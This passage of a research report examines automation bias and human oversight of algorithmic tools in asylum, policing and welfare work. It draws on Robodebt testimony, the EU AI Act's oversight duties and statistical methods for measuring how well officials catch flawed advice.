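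The comparison with officials is loose, though, because these participants chose to delegate a decision from which they profited. An official usually receives the advice whether she wants it or not, and gains little from a wrong refusal except a closed case. Wolff tested something closer to everyday advice in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, giving people recommendations on nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. AI advice influenced their choices about as much as human advice. Advice to keep to a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but advice to accept the sacrifice had little effect. None of these experiments was designed to test asylum, visa, border or police officials.

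### Testimony from Robodebt staff

Evidence from real government offices comes mainly from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2015 demanded money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme used simple automation without machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight.

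Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, when she received no benefits, and nothing in the second half, when she did. The program would spread her income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at 500 dollars each. She would then appear to have hidden 500 dollars a fortnight while on benefits, and she would have to prove that she hadn't.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) states that the responsible department tested the method in 2014. Just over 95% of the debts it produced differed from a manual calculation, though the summary does not give the size of the differences. That year, government lawyers advised that the method might not comply with the law. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019.

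Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions at the benefits agency Centrelink, told the Robodebt royal commission that he could not see how the program had arrived at a debt. Before Robodebt, the debt team would have explained it to him. Now the reasoning seemed "bizarre or magical", and staff had no training in reviewing such decisions, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023). Other staff told the commission that they felt at risk of making wrong decisions and giving people wrong advice about their rights.

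Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, understood what was wrong with Robodebt and warned her department in 2017. "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers," she said, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. She retired that year after her warnings went unheeded, The Canberra Times reports. In an opinion piece, Melissa Donnelly, who leads the public service union, quotes a worker in Sydney with the same complaint: "we all tried to tell them." *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions according to which frontline staff and their bosses knew that the debt recovery was illegal. By then the illegality was public knowledge, so some people may have remembered their doubts as certainty.

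The work affected some employees badly. One told the commission that they had listened to several suicide attempts over the phone and were later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Jeannie-Marie Blake described a customer's suicide and its effect on a colleague, who eventually quit. Blake had also asked Centrelink for a formal apology for its treatment of staff, according to SBS's *Centrelink worker gives passionate speech at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The request suggests that she felt betrayal as well as grief. ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* argues that when leaders stay silent after a crisis, they signal that it was unimportant or none of their business.

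Not everyone reacted like this. The Canberra Times reported that Taren Preston, a social worker in the department, described a culture of "so sad, too bad". Employees who shared that attitude may have felt no distress, and they had little reason to testify about it. The commission concluded that the scheme had harmed the wellbeing and morale of some staff, but it did not assume that its evidence was typical of all of them.

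Official blame mostly departed from Elish's pattern. SBS reports that a later inquiry found two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached the code of conduct. The inquiry named only the two heads. As in the Therac-25 case, investigators had years to work out who was responsible. Meanwhile, frontline staff had to answer calls from the people the scheme had wronged. An organisation's leaders can therefore take the formal blame while its most junior staff bear most of the anger.

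### How far Robodebt resembles asylum and police work

Benefits staff, like asylum caseworkers and police, deal with people who have little money or power and for whom a mistake can be devastating. They too had to defend computer output that they had not produced and could not always explain.

But payslips can show whether someone owes a benefit debt, while nobody can look up whether an asylum seeker would be in danger at home. Moral injury could be worse among asylum and police officials because the government can repay money but cannot undo a killing after a deportation or a night in a cell.

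Benefits staff were also more likely to learn about the harm. People with a false debt rang up to dispute it, often repeatedly, whereas deported people rarely call their caseworker. Because they hear less about the harm, asylum officials may feel guilty less often than Robodebt staff did. In policing, officers who stop the wrong person on the street usually find out within minutes, but detectives may never learn that they helped to convict an innocent person.

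Robodebt is also poor evidence about the effect of computer advice itself, because the program was introduced alongside an unlawful policy, a drive for savings and a heavier workload. Sending out the same false debts by hand would probably have distressed staff too, although the program made it possible to send so many. An accurate, lawful AI tool might cause none of this distress, while errors in a more persuasive tool might be harder to notice than those in Robodebt's crude arithmetic.

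### Relief now and guilt later

An official who follows advice usually believes at the time that it is right, so she has nothing to feel guilty about yet. The cadets' ratings therefore don't show that advice protects officials from distress. Discovering an error later is harder, because she then knows which line of the transcript mattered, and it seems obvious that she should have read it. The bank experiments suggest that people who know about a mistake may hold themselves more responsible if their partner was a computer.

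An official who is relieved to share responsibility with a program may check its advice less, miss more errors and feel more guilt later if those errors come to light. Other officials may keep blaming the program and feel little guilt, but they can still suffer moral injury if they feel that their employer betrayed them by making them use it.

Average scores could hide all this. Suppose a tool makes 99 caseworkers slightly less anxious about refusals, but the hundredth learns that a summary she trusted led to a man's death. The average would probably improve even though she is much worse off.

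### What would show a causal effect

To find out whether AI advice causes moral injury, researchers would have to randomly choose which officials get a tool first, keep both groups under the same policies and targets, and compare their scores on the Moral Injury Outcome Scale for at least a year. Most experiments on moral advice from machines last minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. That is unusually long, but 62 people are far too few for studying a condition that may affect only a few people in a hundred.

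If 5% of officials had serious symptoms without the tool and 10% had them with it, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 42% resigned within a year, as British asylum caseworkers recently did, and researchers lost touch with them, the trial would have to start with about 740 in each group. Both groups together would equal roughly three-quarters of Britain's asylum caseworkers. The trial would need even more people if it assigned whole offices to each group instead of individuals.

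British caseworkers also all have the tools already, so researchers there could instead give a random half of them protected time to read the full transcript and the authority to delay a decision. If that half later had less moral injury, it would support the idea that caseworkers are harmed by signing decisions they cannot check. To test whether guilt comes with learning of a mistake, researchers could also choose at random which caseworkers learn the outcome of appeals against their decisions, and compare how they feel about errors that began with an AI summary and errors that were entirely their own.

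## Rules and working methods meant to keep human review effective

British caseworkers have no guarantee of time to read the full transcript before they sign a decision. European Union law sets some conditions for proper review, but these do not yet apply. Authorities can also change working methods themselves, and researchers have tested a few possible changes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

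The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists examples, including programs that rank visa applicants by predicted risk of overstaying. It also lists software that infers a person's region of origin from recorded speech, which closely resembles the German dialect program.

The Act's *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the authorities that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the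 system's logs for at least six months.

Warning officers about automation bias may do little, since labels in the face-matching experiments influenced volunteers who had been told to ignore them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that the manual contains a warning and that the stop button works, but neither check shows that an officer would reject a wrong score.

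The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so governments can exempt the officials most likely to use such systems. A second reviewer may be impractical when a patrol has seconds to stop someone, but that doesn't justify dropping the check when a detective searches a database with a still photograph.

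For such searches, Article 26 also bars police from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the system's output. The effect of this rule depends largely on what counts as additional evidence, including whether police may rely on a photo line-up that follows directly from the match. Police relied on such a line-up in Robert Williams's case.

A tool like the one that writes the British asylum summaries might be exempt from these duties even in the EU. In its examples, the Commission exempts software that only produces neutral summaries of interviews, which it treats as preparatory work. The exemption does not cover a system that assesses credibility or introduces elements the applicant never mentioned. The Commission also exempts a filing program that neither ranks documents by importance nor omits any. A summary has to leave things out, which means deciding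 what matters, so it is hard to see how it could be neutral in the same sense.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| High-risk system | Date by which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New asylum, visa, border or police system | 2 December 2027 |
| System that a public authority already uses by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
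| AI component of a large EU database, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the date for the databases. As of December 2026, therefore, no asylum, visa or police authority has to comply with either article. If the German dialect program keeps its present design, it could be 13 years old before it has to comply.

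The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one has appeared, on suppliers' quality management. The same amendments softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must support their employees' "AI literacy" but need not guarantee a particular level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

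### The British rule against surrendering discretion

The AI Act does not cover British officials, but British judges have long held that people with a legal power to decide must exercise it themselves. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission for a gravel pit because the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who follows a computer's prompt without thinking could also be "fettering" his discretion.

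They also point to the duty of inquiry, from a 1977 case about schools in Tameside, which requires decision-makers to take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts. A caseworker might satisfy the rule on discretion by thinking hard about an AI summary, but still breach the duty of inquiry by never opening the transcript that mentions the applicant's arrest.

When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, no court had applied these principles to automation bias. A claimant would struggle to prove this bias, because a decision letter does not show how the official reached the decision. The Canadian court in *Haghshenas* was satisfied that an officer had made the decision. Logs, such as records of the questions British caseworkers type into their search tool, could help if claimants' lawyers could obtain them.

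### Green's objection and the case for testing first

Green thinks such rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on face recognition. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, and an agency can adopt a faulty program that the public would have rejected if no human had been involved.

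*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's privacy regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight. These include the beliefs that automation leaves human judgment unaffected and that people allowed to override a system are free to do so.

Polish job centres illustrate the last point. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Formally, there was human oversight throughout, because advisers had the authority to change the category. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

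The supervisor also warns against using human reviewers to excuse a defective system. Even a reviewer who catches every error may act too late. If face recognition wrongly identifies a man, he has already been detained by the time an officer at the station lets him go.

Green would still let governments use human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify a program in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the program improves human decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. The best reply to his objection, largely his own, is that oversight may work in some settings and an agency should find out whether it does before relying on it.

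Research on officials and comparable workers supports this reply. Specialist examiners in the Australian passport study were far better at comparing faces than ordinary officers, and staff on the American child-protection hotline followed wrong risk scores less often than correct ones. The British summary pilot would not meet Green's standard, because specialists removed the faulty summaries they found before caseworkers saw them, so it did not test whether caseworkers would have noticed those faults.

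A test of human review also needs a clear purpose. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, a system's help made volunteers more accurate at matching faces overall, but less accurate on the pairs the system got wrong. That arrangement passes if the aim is to reduce total errors, but fails if the reviewer is there to protect an innocent person from the machine's mistakes, which is usually what politicians promise.

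Public approval may not protect asylum seekers and visa applicants, who cannot vote in the country that decides their cases. Voters might accept a program that treats these applicants unfairly. A favourable test result also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, so an agency would have to repeat the test.

The supervisor's paper adopts four necessary conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override and "fitting intentions", meaning that they want to prevent harm. In the supervisor's view, Robodebt did not meet the last condition, because staff targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Better working methods can help with the first three conditions, but an official whose manager rewards only speed has little reason to use those methods well.

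### Forming a view before seeing the advice

An agency can make officials look at the evidence by having them record a provisional judgment before they see the computer's output. A German caseworker might write "probably from eastern Syria, because he described the market in his home town in detail" before opening the software's dialect percentages. She then starts from her own reading of the evidence, and if she changes her mind, she can see what changed it.

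Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 participants recruited online, who made choices about the nutritional content of meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy thinking hard tended to benefit more. An agency that chose its software by staff preference could easily pick a design that does less to reduce over-reliance.

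Bad advice can still mislead people who make their own judgment first. The volunteers in Hua and colleagues' experiment always gave their own answer before seeing the system's, and its errors still misled them. People who have committed to a judgment in writing may also look for reasons to stand by it. Some of the retired Dutch police officers who chose patrol locations seemed to use the assistant mainly to confirm what they already thought.

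The time needed to form a view before seeing the software's output depends on the task. Comparing two faces takes seconds. Forming a view of an asylum claim before seeing the summary means reading the transcript first, which would use up most of the 23 minutes that the summary saved in the British pilot. The method hardly works with live face recognition, because the officer looks at a passer-by only after an alert. A busy official can also get around it by typing the same provisional answer into every file.

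Authorities can go further and hide a risk label altogether, as Canada does when it sorts overseas visitor visa applications. The evidence that this would help comes from Howard and colleagues' volunteers, who wrongly accepted fewer faces when they saw no "same person" label. Canada's experience is not a fair test of the method.

Hiding advice also deprives officials of it when it is right. Hua and colleagues' volunteers, for example, would have been less accurate overall without the advice. Hiding therefore makes more sense for a red or green category, which an official cannot check and which partly repeats the file, than for a face-matching program much more accurate than she is. Officers may also guess a hidden label from the files they are given.

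### Links to the source and written reasons

Where the official does see the output, software can make it easier to check. If each sentence of an interview summary links to the lines it is based on, a caseworker who doubts that a man was "briefly detained" can read the man's own words in a few seconds. The British pilot version had no such references. The evidence that links would help is indirect. Experiments outside immigration have found more over-reliance when output is hard to verify. Easier verification should therefore reduce it, but these experiments do not show that caseworkers would click the links.

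Links also don't help caseworkers notice omissions. If the summary leaves out the arrest, no link will lead to it, and the accurate references may make the summary seem complete. The supervisor's paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Links could also make decisions less accurate if they look like proof that someone has already checked the summary. Software could instead mark the parts of the transcript that the summary doesn't cite, so that the caseworker knows where to look for omissions.

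An official who has to explain only her overrides can save work by agreeing with the AI's advice. Requiring reasons whether she agrees or overrides removes that incentive and makes her find something in the file to support the advice when she agrees. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-related errors in a laboratory task when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports requiring reasons, though the participants were not officials and did not have to write a paragraph for each case.

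Suppose an officer decides 20 files a day, agrees with the computer on 19 of them and needs three minutes to write reasons for a decision. Writing reasons would take her three minutes a day if she had to explain only overrides, and an hour if she had to explain every decision. Under the second rule, she would probably be pasting in a stock sentence within a week, such as "the assessment is consistent with the evidence". Canadian immigration lawyers already complain about generically worded refusals. A language model that helps with the letters could write a different, convincing reason for each file even if the officer had not thought about any of them.

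The review form could ask the officer to give a fact from the transcript that is not in the summary and explain how it affects the decision, which would be harder to copy. Managers could also require written reasons in only a fifth of cases, chosen at random after the officer has decided. This would cut an hour spent writing reasons to about 12 minutes, and the officer still couldn't predict which decisions she would have to explain.

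### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. White and colleagues tested passport officers, who accepted 14% of false photographs and rejected 6% of genuine ones. If two such officers judged each photograph independently and both had to accept it, they would accept about 2% of false photographs (0.14 × 0.14) but reject about 12% of genuine ones (1 − 0.94 × 0.94).

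In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a good lookalike tends to fool everyone. It disappears if the second officer sees that the first has approved the match and simply agrees. The authority then pays two people but gets only one independent judgment, and each may be less careful because the other is also checking. Article 14 requires the two people to verify a match "separately" but does not specify whether the second may know the first one's answer.

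Having two people work side by side does not seem to be enough to prevent errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events the automation had not reported. The participants were not immigration or police officials, and the experiment did not test two people judging the same case separately, so it is stronger evidence against shared review than against independent review.

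Two people working independently can still make the same error if they rely on the same faulty material, such as an AI summary that omits an arrest. To avoid this, the second reviewer of an asylum claim would need to work from the transcript, without seeing the summary or the first decision, which could take hours. An authority that does not have time to do this for every claim might reserve it for refusals where a mistake could be fatal. Such reviews are also easy to drop when workloads grow, as happened in some British asylum offices, where senior caseworkers stopped checking the technical specialists' assessments.

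### Training with real errors

Most people learn to use a system from examples in which it works. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience rare failures while training for a simulated industrial control task. These participants later checked the system's advice more thoroughly, although some complacency remained. The experiment had only 24 participants. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because learning to doubt recommendations doesn't help when the system gives none.

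The best training material for asylum caseworkers would be summaries that specialists had rejected. Trainees could compare a summary with its transcript to see which details were missing. They would not learn this from a general lecture on AI, and in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to follow its advice. Explaining why a system fails can also backfire. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research in which people who understood why an aid might err trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

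Training people to do the underlying task is difficult too. Towler and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested courses on novices and practitioners. One-hour and half-day courses did not improve accuracy, although 93% of the trainees thought they had improved. The experiment is closer to police and border work than the control-room task is, but it measured skill at matching faces, not resistance to a computer's advice.

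Employers cannot count on experience either. The supervisor's paper cites a 2023 experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Wrong AI suggestions made them less accurate regardless of experience.

Even effective training probably wears off, though the control-room and flight experiments did not follow people for months. An officer may leave a course determined to question every face-recognition alert, then see only correct ones for months. Each one makes checking seem less necessary. Refresher courses would take a few hours a year, and planted test cases could remind her between courses that the system can be wrong.

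### Protected time

All these methods take time, and managers control how much time officials have. The supervisor notes that the time needed depends on the kind of judgment. Deciding whether a picture shows a traffic offence takes longer than confirming that it shows a person driving. By the same logic, a minimum of ten minutes for every file would be too long for some visa applications and far too short for an account of torture.

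There is little direct evidence that extra time improves review. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, a few more seconds did not significantly reduce the harm from the system's errors, and the British inspectors' findings on hurried interviews do not show whether caseworkers with more time would check AI output. Kazim and Tomlinson cite an experiment on electronic prescribing that suggests too light a mental load can increase over-reliance. A bored officer may check as little as an overworked one, so giving officers more time is not enough if their remaining work is just clicking "confirm".

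Protected time is also easily lost. If a manager tells caseworkers to take 15 minutes to compare each summary with its transcript but leaves their targets unchanged, they will do the comparison in their lunch break or not at all. The manager therefore has to reduce the target too. For a caseworker who handles five claims a week, the checks take an hour and a quarter, or about 3% of a 37-hour week. The British summary tool saved 23 minutes per claim in its pilot, so the Home Office could add these checks and still save eight minutes per claim.

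## Measuring the quality of oversight

A manager who gives caseworkers 15 minutes to compare each summary with its transcript still has to check whether they catch more errors. The easiest figure to collect is the share of recommendations they override, but this can be the same for an excellent reviewer and a useless one.

### Two officers with the same override rate

Suppose a program recommends yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Two officers each decide all 1,000 cases, and each overrides 50 recommendations. One reads the files carefully, and 45 of her overrides correct errors while five reject correct recommendations. The other overrides at random to look independent. Because one recommendation in ten is wrong, he corrects five errors and rejects 45 correct recommendations.

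| | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct advice rejected (of 900) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful officer | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Random officer | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The careful officer makes 60 wrong decisions because she misses 55 of the program's errors and adds five of her own. Her colleague makes more wrong decisions than someone who accepts every recommendation. Both officers leave 95% of the recommendations unchanged, as Spanish police do with their risk scores.

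The two officers differ in the share of errors they catch (45% against 5%) and the share of correct advice they reject (0.6% against 5%). An authority needs both figures, because an official who rejected everything would catch every error.

A software fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to estimate something close to these rates at the American child-protection hotline. The program flagged some calls for mandatory investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval, but it had miscalculated some of the risk scores. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and slightly under 34% of the correct ones, which is only slightly better than chance. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of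 those whose risk the program had underestimated and about 30% of the others. "Mistaken" here means only that the program miscalculated the score, and even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child's risk.

An average can also hide careless treatment of one group. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's score and answers but rejects a low scorer with a click. Immigration authorities should therefore calculate both rates separately for favourable and unfavourable outputs.

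### Ability and readiness to object

Signal detection theory, which Howard and colleagues applied to face matching, can also be used to measure how well officials check advice. An official's sensitivity, *d′*, is her ability to tell wrong advice from right advice. Her criterion, *c*, is how much doubt she needs before she objects. The formulas stay the same, but *H* is now the share of errors she catches and *F* is the share of correct advice she rejects. The careful officer has a *d′* of about 2.4. Her colleague's is zero, because he rejects right and wrong advice equally often.

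If the careful officer's manager tells her to object whenever she has a doubt, her criterion falls but her ability stays the same. She might then catch 80 errors but also reject 52 correct recommendations, so she would make 72 wrong decisions instead of 60. This could still be an improvement. If all the recommendations were to refuse asylum, she would wrongly refuse 20 people instead of 55, but wrongly accept 52 instead of 5.

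*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. An official should object when what she has seen is at least *β* times as likely to occur with wrong advice as with right advice, where

*β* = (share of advice that is right / share that is wrong) × (cost of rejecting right advice / cost of missing an error)

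In the example, 900 recommendations are right and 100 are wrong. If missing an error is as bad as objecting to a correct recommendation, *β* is 9 and the officer needs fairly strong evidence of an error before she objects. If missing an error is nine times as bad, *β* is 1 and she should object as soon as the evidence points towards an error. If the supplier then improves the program so that only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and the two mistakes are equally bad, *β* rises to 99 and officials should override less often. A manager who sees only the falling override rate might think they have become complacent.

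An official can have a low *d′* because the signs of a problem were missing from the information they were given. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, distinguishes between whether these signs are available to reviewers and whether reviewers notice them. Testing caseworkers with and without the transcript would show how much missing information lowers their *d′*.

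### Finding out which advice was wrong

Asylum authorities cannot look up the correct decision on a claim, so they have to compare an official's decision with other people's judgments, which can also be wrong.

One option is a blind second decision, in which another caseworker decides the same claim without seeing the first decision or the computer's output. If the two caseworkers disagree, the claim was difficult or one of them made a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence of sound decisions than it seems, because two caseworkers who each refuse 90% of claims at random would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Caseworkers may also agree because they both relied on the same faulty country note.

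A panel of experts can review the file more thoroughly. Its members should write down their own views before they talk, or the most senior person may decide the outcome. They also should not know whether the caseworker followed the software, since this could bias them. Panels are expensive, so managers may send them only disputed cases, which would make the staff look worse than they are. Specialists can also judge poorly, as the low scores of the British asylum checkers show.

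An authority can use appeal results as evidence at no extra cost, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. According to Refugee Council figures in Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, applicants win 36% of the appeals that judges decide, and the success rate is 66% if Home Office reconsiderations are included. These rates may overstate how often refusals are wrong, because people with a strong case have more reason to appeal and judges may hear evidence that the caseworker never had. However, Tuckett reports that a Home Office unit reviews some cases before the hearing, and that 74% of the refusals it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed. At the time of his inspection, the case system could not report appeal results to the offices that had made the decisions, though some had found workarounds.

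Appeals reveal almost nothing about wrongful grants, because nobody appeals against permission to stay. The central casework team found too little evidence in 37 of 47 British grants, a problem that appeals would have missed. If it chose the 47 at random, the true share of grants with too little evidence was probably between 65% and 88%. Some of these applicants may still have been in danger that the caseworker had failed to document.

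Some British visa applicants cannot appeal and must instead ask the Home Office for an administrative review. In the foreword to *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026), Tuckett's predecessor David Bolt writes that the share of decisions overturned on review reflects the quality of the original decisions only if the reviews are sound and applicants consider them an effective remedy. A review usually costs £80 and can take a year or more, so a low number of successful challenges may mean that people have given up.

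### Planted test cases

Airports test their security officers, or screeners, with planted threats, so the right answer is known. In *threat image projection*, software inserts an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the object was a test. If it was, she checks the image again with the test object removed.

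Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined 1.2 million threat image projection tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport added an image of a prohibited item to the scans of 2.9% of bags. To check the scores, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so a screener's score overstates how many real threats she would catch.

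The researchers also asked how many tests it takes to distinguish good screeners from bad ones. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not luck. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*r*₂ = *k r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8, which took 159 images per screener. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, because most screeners now caught nearly everything and their scores were too similar to rank reliably with fewer. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilful or had learned to recognise the pictures.

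Planted cases can also show when attention fades. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. An authority could use similar data to decide how long an officer should watch for face-recognition alerts.

Asylum caseworkers are comparable to airport screeners but handle far fewer cases. If errors were planted at the airport's rate, a caseworker who decides five claims a week for 45 weeks a year would see six or seven of them a year. Reaching 100 would take about 15 years, far longer than most British caseworkers stay in the job. A visa officer who decides 20 files a day could reach 100 in about eight months. Planted errors could therefore help to assess individual visa officers, but in asylum work they are more useful for assessing a whole office or a new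 version of a tool.

Inventing an entire asylum claim is also difficult. Someone would have to write a convincing interview transcript of perhaps 50 pages, and caseworkers who normally decide the claims of people they have interviewed would notice a file from someone they hadn't met. Deleting an arrest from the AI summary of a real claim is easier. But if the caseworker misses the change and the safeguards fail, the Home Office could refuse a real person because of an error it had planted. The case system would have to block the decision until someone had restored the arrest to the summary. Since the false summary might still influence the caseworker, a colleague should then decide the claim from scratch, which would take hours and keep the applicant waiting.

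Testing officials on finished cases with the names changed is safer than testing them on live ones, although people who know they are taking a test may check more carefully than usual. The airport told its screeners that it was monitoring them, but not which of the images were false. ICO's *Human review* also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. Police could test a street officer by putting a volunteer's lookalike on the watchlist and having the volunteer walk past the camera.

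Tests should include correct advice as well as errors. The airport's system did not record false alarms properly, so Buser and colleagues could not separate screeners' ability from their readiness to object. They also warn that a screener who has seen threats only in tests may assume a bag is harmless once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. An asylum office could create the same problem if caseworkers came to assume that managers had planted the errors in summaries.

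### How many cases are enough

A caseworker who catches ten out of ten planted errors may have been lucky. If she usually misses a share *m* of errors, her chance of catching all ten is (1 − *m*)¹⁰, which is still 5% when *m* is about 26%. Her manager can therefore say with 95% confidence only that she misses no more than about a quarter of errors. To bring that limit down to 5%, she would have to catch 59 out of 59.

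A perfect score also makes *d′* infinite. To avoid this, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half a case to the errors caught and one case to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

The same uncertainty applies to dip samples, such as the Home Office's check of AI summaries, in which 45 of 203 (22%) failed. For a random sample of *n* cases in which a share *p* fails, the usual 95% margin of error is

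1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives a margin of error of just under six percentage points either way. Wilson's method, which is more accurate, gives a range of 17% to 28%. Halving the margin would take about four times as many checks. The total number of summaries hardly affects the margin, so 203 checks are about as informative whether caseworkers received 20,000 summaries or 70,000.

The formula accounts only for bad luck in choosing cases. If the 19 summaries with no stated result had all failed too, the rate would be 32%. The calculation does not apply if the specialists mainly picked summaries that looked suspicious.

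The failure rate also does not measure how well caseworkers check the summaries. If they catch 80% of the faulty ones, about 4% of their decisions rest on a faulty summary, compared with about 18% if they catch 20%.

To find the errors officials miss, an authority has to check advice they accepted. Checking only the overrides would show just how often officials wrongly reject advice. In the example of the careful officer, checkers could examine all 50 of her overrides and a random sample of 95 of the 950 recommendations she accepted. Finding six errors in the sample would suggest about 60 in the 950, but the true number could be from about 28 to 124. She could therefore be catching as much as 62% of the errors or as little as 27%. Combining the results of several officers would give a more useful figure, but only for the group.

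A dip sample, however large, comes too late for most applicants. The European Union's data protection supervisor notes that reviewers find errors only after a decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may get no correction. The law firm Burges Salmon reports in its summary, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, that the ICO's draft guidance does not accept occasional spot checks as a substitute for meaningful human involvement in each decision. An authority can use sampling to measure human oversight, but it still has to provide it in every case.

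### Time and nationality

The time an official spends on a case is most informative when it is very short. Someone who had a 50-page transcript open for three minutes did not read all of it. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the official may have left the file open during a break. Managers can also compare how long officials take when they accept the computer's advice with how long they take when they override it. If an override takes 40 minutes longer and officials still have to meet the same case target, they have a strong reason to agree with the computer.

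An overall catch rate may hide unequal treatment of different nationalities. A caseworker who distrusts applicants from one country might catch every error that favours them but miss errors that harm them. Her overall rate could still look normal, so the authority should compare catch rates for both kinds of error by nationality. The UK government's evaluation of the asylum search tool compared the mix of nationalities in its two groups of cases, but this could not show whether caseworkers checked equally well for every nationality.

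Splitting a sample by nationality can leave too few cases in each group to estimate its failure rate precisely. If two of ten summaries for Eritrean applicants fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The authority could check a larger share of cases from small groups, then give each of those cases less weight when it calculates the overall rate. If it tests 20 nationalities separately at the usual 5% level, on average one will appear to differ from the rest by chance alone. A suspicious result is therefore a reason to draw a fresh sample from that nationality before accusing anyone of bias.

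### When people game the measures

Once managers reward a figure, staff may improve the figure without improving their work.

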